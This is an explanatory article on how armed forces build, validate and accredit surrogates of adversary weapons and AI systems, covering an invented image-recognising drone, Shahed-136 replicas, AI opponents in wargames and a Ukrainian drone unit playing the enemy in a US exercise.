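# Surrogate models of adversary AI systems: how they are built, tested and trusted

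## What is a surrogate of an adversary's AI system, and what is it for?

A surrogate is a stand-in for a system that a tester cannot obtain. Armed forces build surrogates because their equipment has to work against foreign weapons, and specimens of foreign weapons are scarce. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) prefers to test against the real thing. For space systems, DOT&E's *Threat Representation* guidance allows a surrogate when the real weapon is impractical to acquire, or when using it would break policy or create unacceptable risks. The system that a surrogate stands for is the original. ("Target" would be the obvious word, but it already means something else to a soldier.)

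A surrogate can be hardware, a simulation, or an AI model that engineers have trained to behave like the adversary's. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, an account of the office's threat-intelligence unit in the 2025 fiscal year, testers can test their own systems against real foreign equipment, or engineers can take it apart and build surrogates from what they learn. When engineers have no equipment to examine, they work from intelligence estimates. The unit now works on AI in adversary systems and is developing models of AI-driven electronic-warfare threats.

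A surrogate can also be a substitute for one's own unfinished machine, which is what "surrogate platform" usually means in DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Engineers fly new autonomy software on a cheap model aircraft, then on a modified fighter, before they install it on the aircraft it was written for. They can eventually compare the surrogate with the finished aircraft, but someone who builds a surrogate of an enemy system may never have the real system to compare it with.

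### An invented drone

Suppose an army faces a small fixed-wing drone that circles above a road with its camera turning, then dives on a vehicle. Jamming its radio link makes no difference, so the army's engineers conclude that the drone picks out vehicles using an onboard image recogniser. This program takes a camera picture and returns a label, such as "truck", with a score for how well the picture matches it.

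Spotters have filmed forty flights, all in summer and in daylight. The drone dived on trucks and armoured vehicles and passed over tractors. Every drone so far has exploded on impact. The army does not know which pictures the recogniser's makers trained it on, what training objective they used, or how often they update it.

The drone is fictional, but the army's problem is common. DoD warns testers that data on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that adversaries hide their capabilities and tactics and mislead observers about them.

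### How far an outsider can reach

Security researchers classify outsiders by the access they have to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets a user inspect the system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity they produce for a given input, and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between.

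Writers disagree on whether white-box access includes information about how the system was developed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a white-box auditor typically does not see the training data. Casper and colleagues put access to data, documentation and methods in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

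The narrow sense suits surrogates better. If one of the drones came down intact, the army might recover the weights and code from its chip and could then run the recogniser on any picture. The training data would still be at the factory, along with most of what the army needs to anticipate the next version.

For now the army has less than black-box access. It cannot choose the recogniser's inputs, except crudely, by parking decoys beside the road, and it never sees the exact picture that reached the camera. It can only infer the recogniser's answer from how the autopilot moves the drone, and the same movement can have several explanations. When the drone passes over a tractor, the recogniser may have labelled the tractor correctly. It may also have returned "truck" with a score too low to trigger a dive, or the flight program may have ruled out attacks on that stretch of road.

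Outside evaluators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are better placed. Most of them have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so they can at least choose their questions and record the answers. They still don't see most of the system's behaviour, because the space of possible inputs is too large for sampling to cover efficiently, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out.

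### Three uses and the fidelity each one needs

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the original on the behaviour that a stated use depends on, so the word means very little without that use. A researcher in GTRI's *Evaluating fidelity of a simulation*, from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, says that nobody can rate a simulator's fidelity without considering the tasks it has to support. The validation rules that DoD (2024) reissued likewise require that each model's credibility be established for a specific intended use.

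The army might want its surrogate as an opponent for its air-defence crews to shoot at and its own robotic vehicles to hide from. DoD recommends this kind of adversarial testing, with simulated enemy AI, to expose weak points in one's own system. The surrogate has to be hard to beat in the same way as the original. It should arrive at the same speed and height, find about as many trucks, and leave the crew as little time to react. Its internal workings don't matter, so a human pilot with a video link could replace the recogniser, as long as the dives came at a realistic pace and about as often as the original's.

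A surrogate used to develop a countermeasure must have weaknesses that the original shares. Suppose the army wants to paint its trucks in a pattern that the enemy's recogniser fails to label. Its designers will try thousands of patterns on the surrogate and keep the ones that work. Those patterns should also fool the original, even in pictures of a kind the enemy's engineers never anticipated. The original may have other weaknesses that the surrogate lacks, but this doesn't affect whether the paint works. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) notes that attacks built on a more accessible model may then work on a model the attacker cannot reach.

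Prediction is the most demanding use of a surrogate. A commander might want to know whether an adversary's drone will dive on an ambulance parked next to a tank. The surrogate then has to give the same answer as the original in that particular scene, which nobody has filmed. DoD lists insight into likely enemy tactics and responses among the benefits of adversarial testing, but concedes that the assumptions behind a simulated adversary may not fully represent the real one. This matters less in an exercise, where a somewhat inaccurate opponent can still give the crews useful practice, than in prediction, where a small inaccuracy may make the answer about the ambulance wrong.

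A surrogate can meet one of these requirements and fail others. Suppose the original and the surrogate examine the same hundred photographs of trucks, and each misses a different ten. As an opponent, the surrogate is exactly right, because it finds nine trucks in ten, as the original does. But the two agree on only eighty photographs. The surrogate finds all ten trucks that the original misses, so anyone who uses it to predict which trucks will escape the original will be wrong about all ten. A camouflage designer who studies the surrogate's ten failures will be studying trucks that the original recognised.

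### Where a learned system's behaviour comes from

In an ordinary program, an engineer writes the rule. Nobody writes the rule by which an image recogniser tells a truck from a tractor. Its makers collect pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$, attach a correct label $y_i$ to each, and choose a general-purpose formula $f_\theta$ that turns a picture into a label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, often millions of them. They also choose a loss function $L$, which gives a high number for a bad answer and a low one for a good answer. Training is the search for weights that make the average loss small:

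$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The search usually starts from random weights, or from those of an existing model. The computer runs a batch of pictures through the formula, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and adjusts each one a little in the better direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. The makers then test the result and load the weights onto the drone.

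The sum includes only the training pictures. On any other picture, the recogniser gives whatever answer the final weights produce. DoD gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision software makes it stop at anything of a certain red, whatever the shape. If every stop sign in the training set was red and nothing else was, then "red" and "red octagon" would have scored equally well in training. The two rules would give different results only when the car met something red that wasn't an octagon, such as an awning. Engineers call this underspecification, and it causes most of the trouble with surrogates. Gaps in the data cause similar problems. The National Academies observe that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in it.

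To rebuild the drone's recogniser, then, the army would need to know its training choices, meaning everything that shaped the final weights:

- The data: which pictures, from which cameras, countries and seasons, and how many of them came from a simulator.
- The labels. Somebody had to decide whether a pickup with a machine gun counts as a military vehicle.
- The architecture, which is the layout and size of the formula, and any existing model that supplied the starting weights.
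- The objective. A loss function that punishes a missed tank more than a wasted dive will produce a more trigger-happy drone. In systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), a reward signal plays this part.
- The random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the pictures. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights.
- The stopping point, since further training keeps changing the weights.
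- Later tuning: compression to fit a small chip, the score that the drone requires before it dives, and any retraining on pictures from the front.

Even if an enemy engineer handed over the source code, most of this list could remain open. DoD notes that the exact patterns a learned component relies on depend on the training data as well as on the code and the design goals.

### What physics gives away about a missile

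Like an adversary's AI system, a foreign missile is secret, but observers can still work out a lot about it. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a declassified CIA article, explains how American analysts did this with Soviet test flights. They intercepted the measurements that a missile radioed to its engineers, but they had no key showing which channel carried which measurement, and they didn't know the scale of any of them.

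Physics supplied much of the key. A rocket with constant thrust gets lighter at a steady rate as it burns fuel, so its acceleration $a$ has to rise along a particular curve:

$$a\,(K_1 - t) = K_2$$

Here $t$ is time, $K_1$ is the initial weight divided by the rate at which the engine burns propellant, and $K_2$ is the thrust divided by the same rate. A channel that followed this curve was probably the accelerometer. Analysts could then extend the curve past engine shutdown to the time when acceleration would become infinite because the weight would have reached zero. In Brandwein's illustration, the second stage burns for 145 seconds and shuts down at 250 seconds, and the extended curve reaches infinity at 308 seconds. At the same burn rate, the payload and empty stage would have taken the remaining 58 seconds to burn, so together they weighed 58/145, or two fifths, as much as the propellant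 the stage had burned. The payload alone must have weighed less than that.

Propellant sloshing gave analysts another clue. When the tank is full enough, the sloshing rate depends only on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration, so an analyst who knew the acceleration could time the sloshing and calculate the diameter. Some of the methods relied more on comparison with American missiles than on pure physics, and Brandwein admits that one wrong conclusion would spread errors through the rest. Still, data from a few seconds of flight limited what the rest of the flight could look like, because the same few constants applied throughout.

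Nothing comparable connects a recogniser's answer on one photograph to its answer on another. Similar pictures usually get similar labels, but not always. According to the National Academies, a little added noise, perhaps too faint for a person to notice, can confuse an AI system.

Radars used to be comparable to missiles, but they are becoming less so. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an aircraft's jamming equipment identifies a hostile radar and then applies a countermeasure prepared in advance, but this works less well as programmable radars with unknown behaviours replace fixed analogue ones. The size of the antenna still limits how narrow a beam a radar can form, but software now determines how the radar uses that beam. Even software without machine learning poses this difficulty, since DoD considers large conventional programs nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively.

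### Copying the drone

The drone is part missile and part recogniser, and the army can copy the first part much better than the second.

| Property of the drone | What the army has to go on | In the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, turning circle, dive angle | Film and radar tracks | Copied, within measurement error |
| Endurance | The longest flight on film; estimates of battery size | Copied as a range |
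| Sharpness of the camera | Lens width, from photographs | Limited by optics |
| Delay between a truck's appearance and the dive | Film | Copied for summer daylight |
| Share of trucks and tractors it dives on | Forty flights | Copied as a rough rate |
| Response to snow, nets, painted patterns, ambulances | Nothing | Guessed |
| Score required for a dive | Nothing direct | Guessed |
| Behaviour of the next version | Nothing | Guessed |

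Physics can predict a little of the recogniser's behaviour. At a distance of three kilometres, a lens two centimetres wide blurs together details less than about ten centimetres apart, and training cannot restore detail that the lens never passed. The army can use this limit to estimate roughly the range at which the drone becomes unable to distinguish two similar vehicles. At closer range, where the picture is good, optics cannot predict which label the recogniser will choose.

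The army can fill the gaps by training its own recogniser. It would collect photographs of trucks, pick an architecture that fits on a small chip, and adjust the surrogate until it dives and passes in the same places as the drone on film. The surrogate's behaviour would then be based on evidence only for the kinds of scenes that were filmed. In other conditions, such as snow or a painted truck, its behaviour would depend on the army's choice of photographs, architecture and seed. The enemy may also have staged some of the filmed flights to mislead the spotters. If its engineers loaded new weights after the thirtieth flight, the forty films show two different originals, and a surrogate fitted to all of them may match neither.

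## How do armed forces build and approve stand-ins for enemy systems?

In the United States, several groups besides the builders help decide whether to trust a surrogate of an enemy drone. Intelligence analysts describe the original, a team led from outside the builders' agency compares the surrogate with that description, and a test agency approves or rejects the surrogate for a particular use.

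### From threat report to test range

Analysts first assess the enemy systems that a new American weapon is likely to meet, and testers then choose the most important ones. According to DOT&E, the threat report for missile defence, for example, guides the tests and drives the development of surrogates. TETRA, the threat-intelligence unit that DOT&E set up with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 2000, connects the analysts with the testers.

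The next step is to look for a specimen. Foreign materiel exploitation means taking apart and testing foreign equipment that a country has captured or bought. TETRA lists the fifty items that testers want most, and it worked on dozens of acquisitions in fiscal year 2025. Engineers who have a specimen can weigh it, run its engine and record its signals.

Some surrogates are full-sized objects. A Navy department at Point Mugu, California, builds and operates targets for ships and aircraft to train against, according to *Point Mugu's Target Mission Shapes Navy Lethality*, from the Department of War (as the Pentagon now calls itself). Other surrogates are electronic, such as an emulator that transmits a foreign radar's signals. In fiscal year 2025, TETRA finished ten radio-frequency models, ten infrared or optical models, and more than fifty "closed-loop" models, which react to what the system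 under test does.

TETRA's database covers about 3,380 threats and describes more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, simulations and pieces of foreign equipment. Several entries may concern the same threat, so many threats probably have no stand-in.

AI is a newer part of the work. TETRA reviewed 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports, mostly about methods. The reports cover how to model enemy systems that adapt to the signals they receive, how to build adaptive test environments, what to measure, how to retrain software quickly, and what policies testers need. DOT&E reports how many radio-frequency and infrared models TETRA finished but gives no count for AI-driven models.

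### Validation and accreditation

The instruction that DoD reissued in 2024 gives the main terms fixed meanings:

- A specific intended use is a detailed statement of why someone is using a model. It covers the kind of problem, how they will run the model, and what sort of output they want from it.
- A referent is "a codified body of knowledge about something being modeled or simulated".
- Verification means checking that a model matches its developer's own description and specifications.
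- Validation means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world, from the perspective of the specific intended use.
- Accreditation is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

For the invented drone, the referent would be the forty films, the radar tracks and whatever the analysts have concluded from them. Suppose the surrogate's specification requires it to dive on anything it scores above 0.8 as a truck. Verification would check that it does so, and validation would check whether the enemy's drones dive on the same things. A test agency might then accredit the surrogate for measuring how fast air-defence crews react, but that accreditation would not cover using it to choose camouflage.

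The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the final validation authority for representations of foreign forces. Each armed service has that authority over models of its own forces, which are easier to validate because the Army, for example, can drive one of its own tanks and compare it with the model.

The U.S. Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017) requires the leader of a validation team to be independent of the agency that developed the surrogate. The team includes the developers, intelligence analysts, testers and TETRA. They write a report that lists the differences between the surrogate and the approved intelligence about the threat, and explains how those differences could affect a test. If new intelligence arrives, they may have to amend the report or start again. The report does not authorise use of the surrogate,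 which requires a separate accreditation decision. The instruction had a five-year expiry clause, but *Modeling & Simulation*, a web page of the Navy's test command, OPTEVFOR, still listed it in July 2026.

Surrogates that the Navy uses only for training have historically needed no validation. If a programme wants to use one in a weapons test, the surrogate has to go through the whole validation process.

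### Real weapons first, white cards last

For space systems, DOT&E's guidance on threat representation ranks the options for a test, with the real enemy system first. If nobody has the real system, the service should try to obtain it before the test. An accredited surrogate comes second and an accredited simulation third. The last resort is a "white card", on which an exercise controller writes an event, such as the loss of a satellite link, and the operators respond as though it had happened. For other kinds of weapon, the guidance calls for an adequate representation of the threat and a comparison of that representation with the threat's real attributes, but it doesn't rank the options.

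The ranking makes sense because each step down is less likely to reveal something unexpected. A real jammer may do something that no analyst predicted. A surrogate's behaviour depends on what its builders knew or guessed, and a white card contains only what the controller thought of. If a controller hands a convoy commander a card reading "a drone has hit your second truck", the exercise can show how the convoy copes with losing a truck, but not whether the drone would have chosen that truck.

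### American copies of the Shahed-136

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian attack drone that Russia also builds and has fired at Ukraine in large numbers. It has a propeller and a delta wing, and it destroys itself when it hits its target. It usually follows a path programmed before launch, so it resembles the missile half of the invented drone much more than the recogniser.

In May 2025 the U.S. Air Force asked companies for a cheap target drone that could replicate the Shahed's characteristics (*Radio-Controlled Class 3 Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Target Drone*, 2025). By August it wanted a "1:1 copy (form, fit and function)", according to Defense One's *USAF seeks 'exact replica' of Shahed drone to help develop defenses* (2025). It planned to buy sixteen, with an option on twenty more, and to develop and test defences against them. It would not supply a technical data package, and The Aviationist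 (2025) reported that companies would not get a drone to copy either.

The "exact replica" did not have to match the original in every respect. It needed to fly only fifty miles, although the original can fly more than a thousand. Defense One and The Defense Post's *US Wants Shahed Drone Replicas to Build, Improve Countermeasures* both give the fifty-mile figure, but The Aviationist gives the required range as over 2,500 kilometres. The Defense Post adds that the replica did not have to work without GPS or evade radar.

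The short range is reasonable for a test of guns and missiles, because the crew firing at a Shahed doesn't see the first thousand kilometres of its flight. The GPS exemption matters more, because if the original can hold its course when jamming blocks GPS and the replica can't, a test on the replica will make jamming look more effective than it is.

One likely candidate, the FLM 136, already existed. It is a target drone sold by SpektreWorks, an Arizona company that worked from a Shahed recovered by Ukrainian forces, according to FlightGlobal. In the table, the Shahed's figures come from *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The FLM 136's dimensions and weights come from Army Technology, and its speed and range from FlightGlobal.

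| | Shahed-136 | FLM 136 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.3–3.5 m | 3 m |
| Wingspan | 2.5–3 m | 2.5 m |
| Take-off weight | 200 kg | at most 81.5 kg |
| Payload | 20–50 kg | up to 18 kg |
| Speed | about 180 km/h | 101 km/h, cruising |
| Range | 1,000–2,500 km | about 650 km |

The FLM 136 looks like a Shahed and has a similar wingspan, so it might serve well enough for teaching soldiers to recognise one. Its slower speed would be a problem in other tests. If a radar crew detects a Shahed thirty kilometres away, flying at 180 km/h, the drone arrives in ten minutes. An FLM 136 at cruising speed would take almost eighteen, so a crew that had practised only on the copy would expect nearly eight minutes more than it had. The Aviationist thought SpektreWorks would probably need an upgraded version to compete for the Air Force's order.

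SpektreWorks' design also became a weapon, called LUCAS, which American forces fired at Iran in 2026. "We took them back to America, made them better, and fired them right back," said Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, as Sandboxx reports. Improving the design would have been a mistake in a surrogate, because each improvement makes it less like the original.

The original drone is also changing. According to CSIS, Russia has developed new warheads for it, Iran has reinforced it with steel, and both have used wing materials that probably scatter radar waves. A replica without radar-evading features could therefore be easier to detect than the drones now in production.

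Training exercises can use much looser copies. TWZ's *These Planes Are Mimicking Enemy Shahed-136 Drones In U.S. Military War Games* describes an exercise off the coast of Georgia in which fighter pilots hunted two crewed light aircraft standing in for Shaheds. Their operator, KestrelX, uses human pilots because American airspace rules restrict real drones. On one mission the planes flew about a thousand feet above the sea at roughly 120 miles per hour (193 km/h), which is closer to the Shahed's speed than the FLM 136's cruising speed is. The fighter pilots had a lot of trouble detecting them at first, then adjusted their approach and did better. The exercise needed small, slow aircraft that were hard to find, so it didn't matter that people were flying them.

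More advanced aircraft are harder to copy. *Air Force Wants Family Of Expendable Target Drones That Can Mimic Everything* (Newdick, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Air Force asked industry for a family of targets to represent everything from hobby drones to stealth fighters. The current choices include converted F-16 fighters, which are not stealthy and are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, and a drone about twenty feet long, which is much smaller than many of the aircraft it might have to represent. Newdick writes that years of attempts to acquire a stealthy target have made very little progress. The Air Force knows in general what such a target would need, including a particular radar return and heat signature, but has trouble producing one cheap enough to shoot down.

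### When the intelligence is wrong

Analysts have had plenty of chances to study the Shahed-136. Ukraine has recovered the wreckage of many and put one on display in Kyiv. Yet estimates of its range still differ. CSIS cites some of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres and a DIA estimate of 2,500 kilometres.

This is awkward for validation. Let $o$ be the original's true range, $r$ the range given in the referent, and $s$ the range of the surrogate. The surrogate's error is then

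$$s - o = (s - r) + (r - o)$$

A validation team can measure $s - r$, the difference between the surrogate and the approved intelligence. It cannot measure $r - o$, the error in the intelligence, unless it has a specimen or other independent evidence. If engineers build a surrogate with a range of 2,500 kilometres to match the DIA's figure, the validation report will show no difference. But if the true range is 1,500 kilometres, the surrogate flies 1,000 kilometres too far. The report would list a surrogate with the correct range as 1,000 kilometres short.

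U.S. Navy rules allow programmes to use only threat data that the Navy's intelligence staff has validated. This makes sense because programmes that chose their own intelligence might pick whatever made their weapons look effective. But a mistake in the approved data on an enemy system can enter every surrogate of that system, and every validation report will then repeat it. TETRA signs a report to certify that the intelligence was accurate, current and from authorised sources, but it too can judge accuracy only from the available evidence.

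The U.S. Navy's previous rules, *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets, and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2007), treated the two kinds of error as one. They stated that DOT&E's approval of a report confirmed an adequate comparison of the simulation "to the threat", but they required a comparison only with threat data approved by the DIA.

Builders and validators may also rely on the same intelligence. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) forbids testers to validate a model with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. Testers can collect fresh data on an American system, but they may have only one set of reports on a foreign one. If engineers built the surrogate from those reports, checking it against the same reports mainly shows that the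 engineers followed them correctly, which is closer to verification than to validation.

The army with the forty films could follow this rule by fitting its surrogate to the first thirty and checking it against the last ten. If the enemy had loaded new weights after the thirtieth flight, the surrogate might do badly on those ten, which would give the army some warning. The check would still not show how well the surrogate matches the enemy system in snow.

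Even correct intelligence may reveal very little about a recogniser. It might be one sentence, such as "dives on trucks and armoured vehicles, ignores tractors". If that sentence were entirely correct, $r - o$ would be zero for everything it covers, but thousands of different recognisers would still match it.

### Conditions that nobody has observed

In a 2016 memorandum, *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test*, DOT&E's then director, Michael Gilmore, wrote that testers should not accredit a model until they had rigorously compared its predictions with live data, "if possible". Testers often need to know how a system will behave in conditions where they have no real-world data, but Gilmore called it "extremely dangerous" to extend a model's results to conditions significantly different from those in which they had validated it. He also complained of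 several cases in which people had looked at live and simulated results side by side, decided that they were "close enough", and accredited the model. If the data were inadequate, he wanted testers to set the model aside, collect more data, or state clearly which parts they had not validated.

Manual 5000.102 incorporated and cancelled this memorandum in December 2024. It keeps the requirement to validate a model in the region where testers intend to use it, and warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation. It drops the phrase "extremely dangerous" and sets out what testers can do when they lack data. These methods would help the army with some parts of the drone more than others.

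Physical laws may justify extending results from one set of conditions to another, if testers understand the model's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. The army could use these laws to predict how the airframe will handle in cold, dense air, but not how the recogniser will label a snow-covered truck.

Testers may also break a model into parts and validate each part and the connections between parts. For the drone, the recogniser would be the part that nobody could check. Gilmore accepted that checking parts was useful, but was most interested in whether the parts, working together, represented the real system.

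If there are no live data for a numerical comparison, the manual suggests a sensitivity analysis, a comparison with a more detailed model, or a review by experts. In a sensitivity analysis, the army would vary its guesses and see whether the answer changed. It might train ten recognisers on different collections of photographs and show each one the ambulance beside the tank. If only five dived, the army would know that its answer depended on a guess. If all ten dived, it would have somewhat better grounds for a prediction, though the enemy's engineers might have made a choice that none of the ten reflected.

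The manual also requires testers to estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation, and it shrinks as testers collect more samples. Systematic uncertainty comes from an unknown but constant error, and more samples do nothing to reduce it. If each simulated attack varies randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the constant error is $b$, the typical error of an average over $n$ attacks is

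$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Increasing the number of simulated attacks from 100 to 10,000 cuts the random part of the error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, to a tenth. It doesn't change the bias $b$, which includes any mistake in the referent, so a surrogate can give very consistent results over thousands of runs and still be wrong.

Testers have to estimate $b$ even when they cannot compare the model with the real system. The manual allows Fermi estimates, which are rough but educated guesses. Testers could start from the spread between published estimates for the Shahed's range, but it is hard to see what they could base even a rough number on for the chance that a drone will dive on an ambulance. An expert could supply one, though it would be much less informative than a measured error.

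### What testers can ask of an American developer

When the AI system belongs to their own side, American testers can ask for far more. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It directs test organisations to work with the programme manager so that contracts give them access to:

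- the training and validation datasets;
- the models themselves, including their architectures and trained parameters (the weights);
- the training methods, including the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much the weights change at each step;
- the developer's computing environment and its records of successive versions.

Testers need access detailed enough to evaluate the performance results that the developer reports. They also keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, including kinds of example absent from training. Their plans must state when, how and how often the developer trains the model. Where it matters, they consider whether compressing the model to run on different hardware has changed its behaviour.

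This covers most of the training choices that the army would need to rebuild the drone's recogniser. The Pentagon wants all of it just to check a cooperative supplier's figures, but an army can't require an opponent to provide it. Even with full access, repeated training runs on the same inputs may produce different models, according to the manual.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the test procedures for it are the most mature. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but is due to be updated when test procedures for them mature. As of July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the December 2024 edition with no changes. An enemy jammer trained by reinforcement learning would therefore use a method that the manual doesn't cover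 even for American equipment, which testers could inspect fully. Some of the adaptive threats that TETRA is helping to model may well have learned this way.

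## How well do AI opponents in exercises, wargames and cyber ranges represent real ones?

Somebody has to decide how to use a copy of an enemy drone. Soldiers who play the enemy make such decisions in a field exercise. Another team of players makes them in a wargame, and a team of friendly hackers makes them in a cyber range (a closed network built for practice). American planners, who call their own side blue and the enemy red, now want AI to play red, so the AI has to represent the enemy's judgement as well as its equipment.

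### Playing well and playing like the enemy

An AI can be very hard to beat without behaving like any real opponent. Suppose a convoy chooses each morning between an open road and a forest track, and an enemy drone crew can watch only one of them. If the crew watches the route the convoy takes, the convoy loses six trucks on the road or two in the forest, where trees hide the rest. Otherwise it loses none.

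A program built on game theory would look for the red strategy that does best against a convoy that always finds its best reply. Let $q$ be the probability that the crew watches the road. The road then costs the convoy $6q$ trucks on average, and the forest costs it $2(1-q)$. The convoy will take the cheaper route, so the crew wants to make the cheaper one as expensive as possible:

$$\max_q \; \min\{\,6q,\; 2(1-q)\,\}$$

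The answer is $q = 1/4$. The crew watches the forest three days in four, and the convoy loses an average of 1.5 trucks a day whichever route it takes.

Suppose the real crew always watches the road, as its manual requires. The convoy could then take the forest track every day and lose nothing. It would never discover this by practising against the game-theoretic opponent, because its average losses there are the same on both routes. The formula includes the rules of the game and what each side stands to lose, but not the enemy's habits.

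Resemblance needs a separate measure. If the real enemy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $P(a \mid s)$, and the AI takes it with probability $Q(a \mid s)$, then the gap between them in that situation is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|P(a \mid s) - Q(a \mid s)\big|$$

This measure runs from 0, for identical behaviour, to 1. For the drone crew it is 0.75, even though the AI is playing perfectly. Calculating it requires knowing $P$.

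### What the Marines and the Air Force want from AI

The Marine Corps has chosen a strong AI player as the opponent in "Mindgame", an online tournament scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Service members, government civilians and contractors could apply to play against it in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot developed the AI using what the Marine Corps calls "computational game-theory techniques". Officials told applicants that it would adapt during play and "actively try to outmaneuver them", but they didn't promise that it would fight like any particular country's forces.

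That seems fine for a tournament with prizes, since a Marine who beats the AI has shown some skill at the game. But the win doesn't show that the same plan would beat the Chinese navy, which may never consider the moves the AI chose.

*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Air Force asked industry for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a wargame. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that the tools his staff use to explore American plans "apply equally well on the 'red' side". He also said, "Adversaries may think differently than we do," and suggested that AI might help if his staff could build personas of commanders and operators.

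These remarks are hard to reconcile unless the Air Force has a lot of intelligence on how Chinese commanders decide. If it gives its own planning tool a list of Chinese ships and missiles, the tool will find good uses for them, but perhaps the same ones an American planner would find. Making the tool play like a Chinese commander requires evidence of how Chinese commanders think. David Deptula, a retired general at the same event, pointed out that China hasn't recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe, whereas the army with the invented drone had forty films to draw on. Niewood said that the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies on how adversaries might use AI in war. That may help, though nobody can check such an estimate against how adversaries would really use it.

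### A Ukrainian drone unit plays the enemy

People can also stand in for the enemy, including people who have spent years at war. About 3,500 American troops took part in Combined Resolve, an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, in April and May 2026, according to Meduza's *WSJ* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The resident opposing force at Hohenfels is an American infantry battalion. Its drone trainer describes its work as "threat replication" in the U.S. Army's *Soldiers refine sUAS skills during Drone Validation Course at JMRC*. The battalion had recently formed a drone company to copy threats seen in Ukraine and elsewhere (Wharton, 2026, *Eerie Company*). For this exercise, the Army reinforced the battalion with crews from Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis.

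The Journal's sources described a one-sided defeat in which reconnaissance drones spotted the dust raised by heavy vehicles and attack drones followed. NDTV's *US Weapons Faced Off Against Ukraine Drones In War Drill* relays the report that the Ukrainians scored kills so quickly that the organisers had to send "destroyed" American vehicles back in as fresh units.

Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the American companies, thinks this leaves out part of what happened. In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*, he writes that within hours his soldiers changed how they occupied positions. They spread out, hid their armoured vehicles under heavy trees, and drove through steep gullies because they expected Nemesis to dominate the roads. They still lost tanks and troop carriers. But Watson calls the human crews behind the drones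 "a weak point we learned to target", and says the skies cleared of drones when his company went after those crews.

The two accounts agree on the main point, that the Ukrainians were a demanding opponent and the Americans improved. The Ukrainian crews reacted to whatever the Americans tried, so a script could hardly have applied the same pressure. In *Training to Win at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center* (Preston, 2026), the American brigade's commander called the opposing force "a living, breathing, thinking enemy".

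The exercise could not imitate explosions. NDTV explains that an observer declared a kill when a drone flew over or close to a vehicle. This probably gives a fair idea of how fast the drone crews could find and reach vehicles, but a much poorer idea of how many drones would have hit or what their warheads would have done to a tank. The exercise also gives little support for Watson's view that armour protected his crews, because nobody fired live warheads at the armour.

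It is also unclear which adversary the Ukrainians represented. They know Russian drone crews from being attacked by them, but they flew with their own methods, and a Russian or Chinese unit would have different equipment and orders. They may not have been meant to imitate a particular adversary. Ukrainian crews had overwhelmed NATO troops at an earlier exercise, Hedgehog 2025, where an Estonian officer said that "the goal was to create friction, stress for the units, and cognitive overload", according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*.

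Military experts also disagree about whether the war in Ukraine is the right model for the next one. Some American officers think drones dominate there only because the front barely moves, and that a war of movement would make tanks important again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, thinks the front barely moves because of the drones. An exercise can't easily settle this, since its organisers choose the ground and the missions.

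For anyone worried about AI, the most important detail is that people flew the drones. An Army representative said the Americans used electronic warfare better as the exercise went on, and Watson credited the hunt for operators. Both methods target the link between a drone and the person flying it. Breaking that link would not stop the invented drone, so troops who had learned to beat Nemesis would have to learn other ways to stop it.

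### Language models and human players

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are a tempting choice to play red, the opposing side, because they will attempt any role a user describes. Several studies have tested how closely they match human players.

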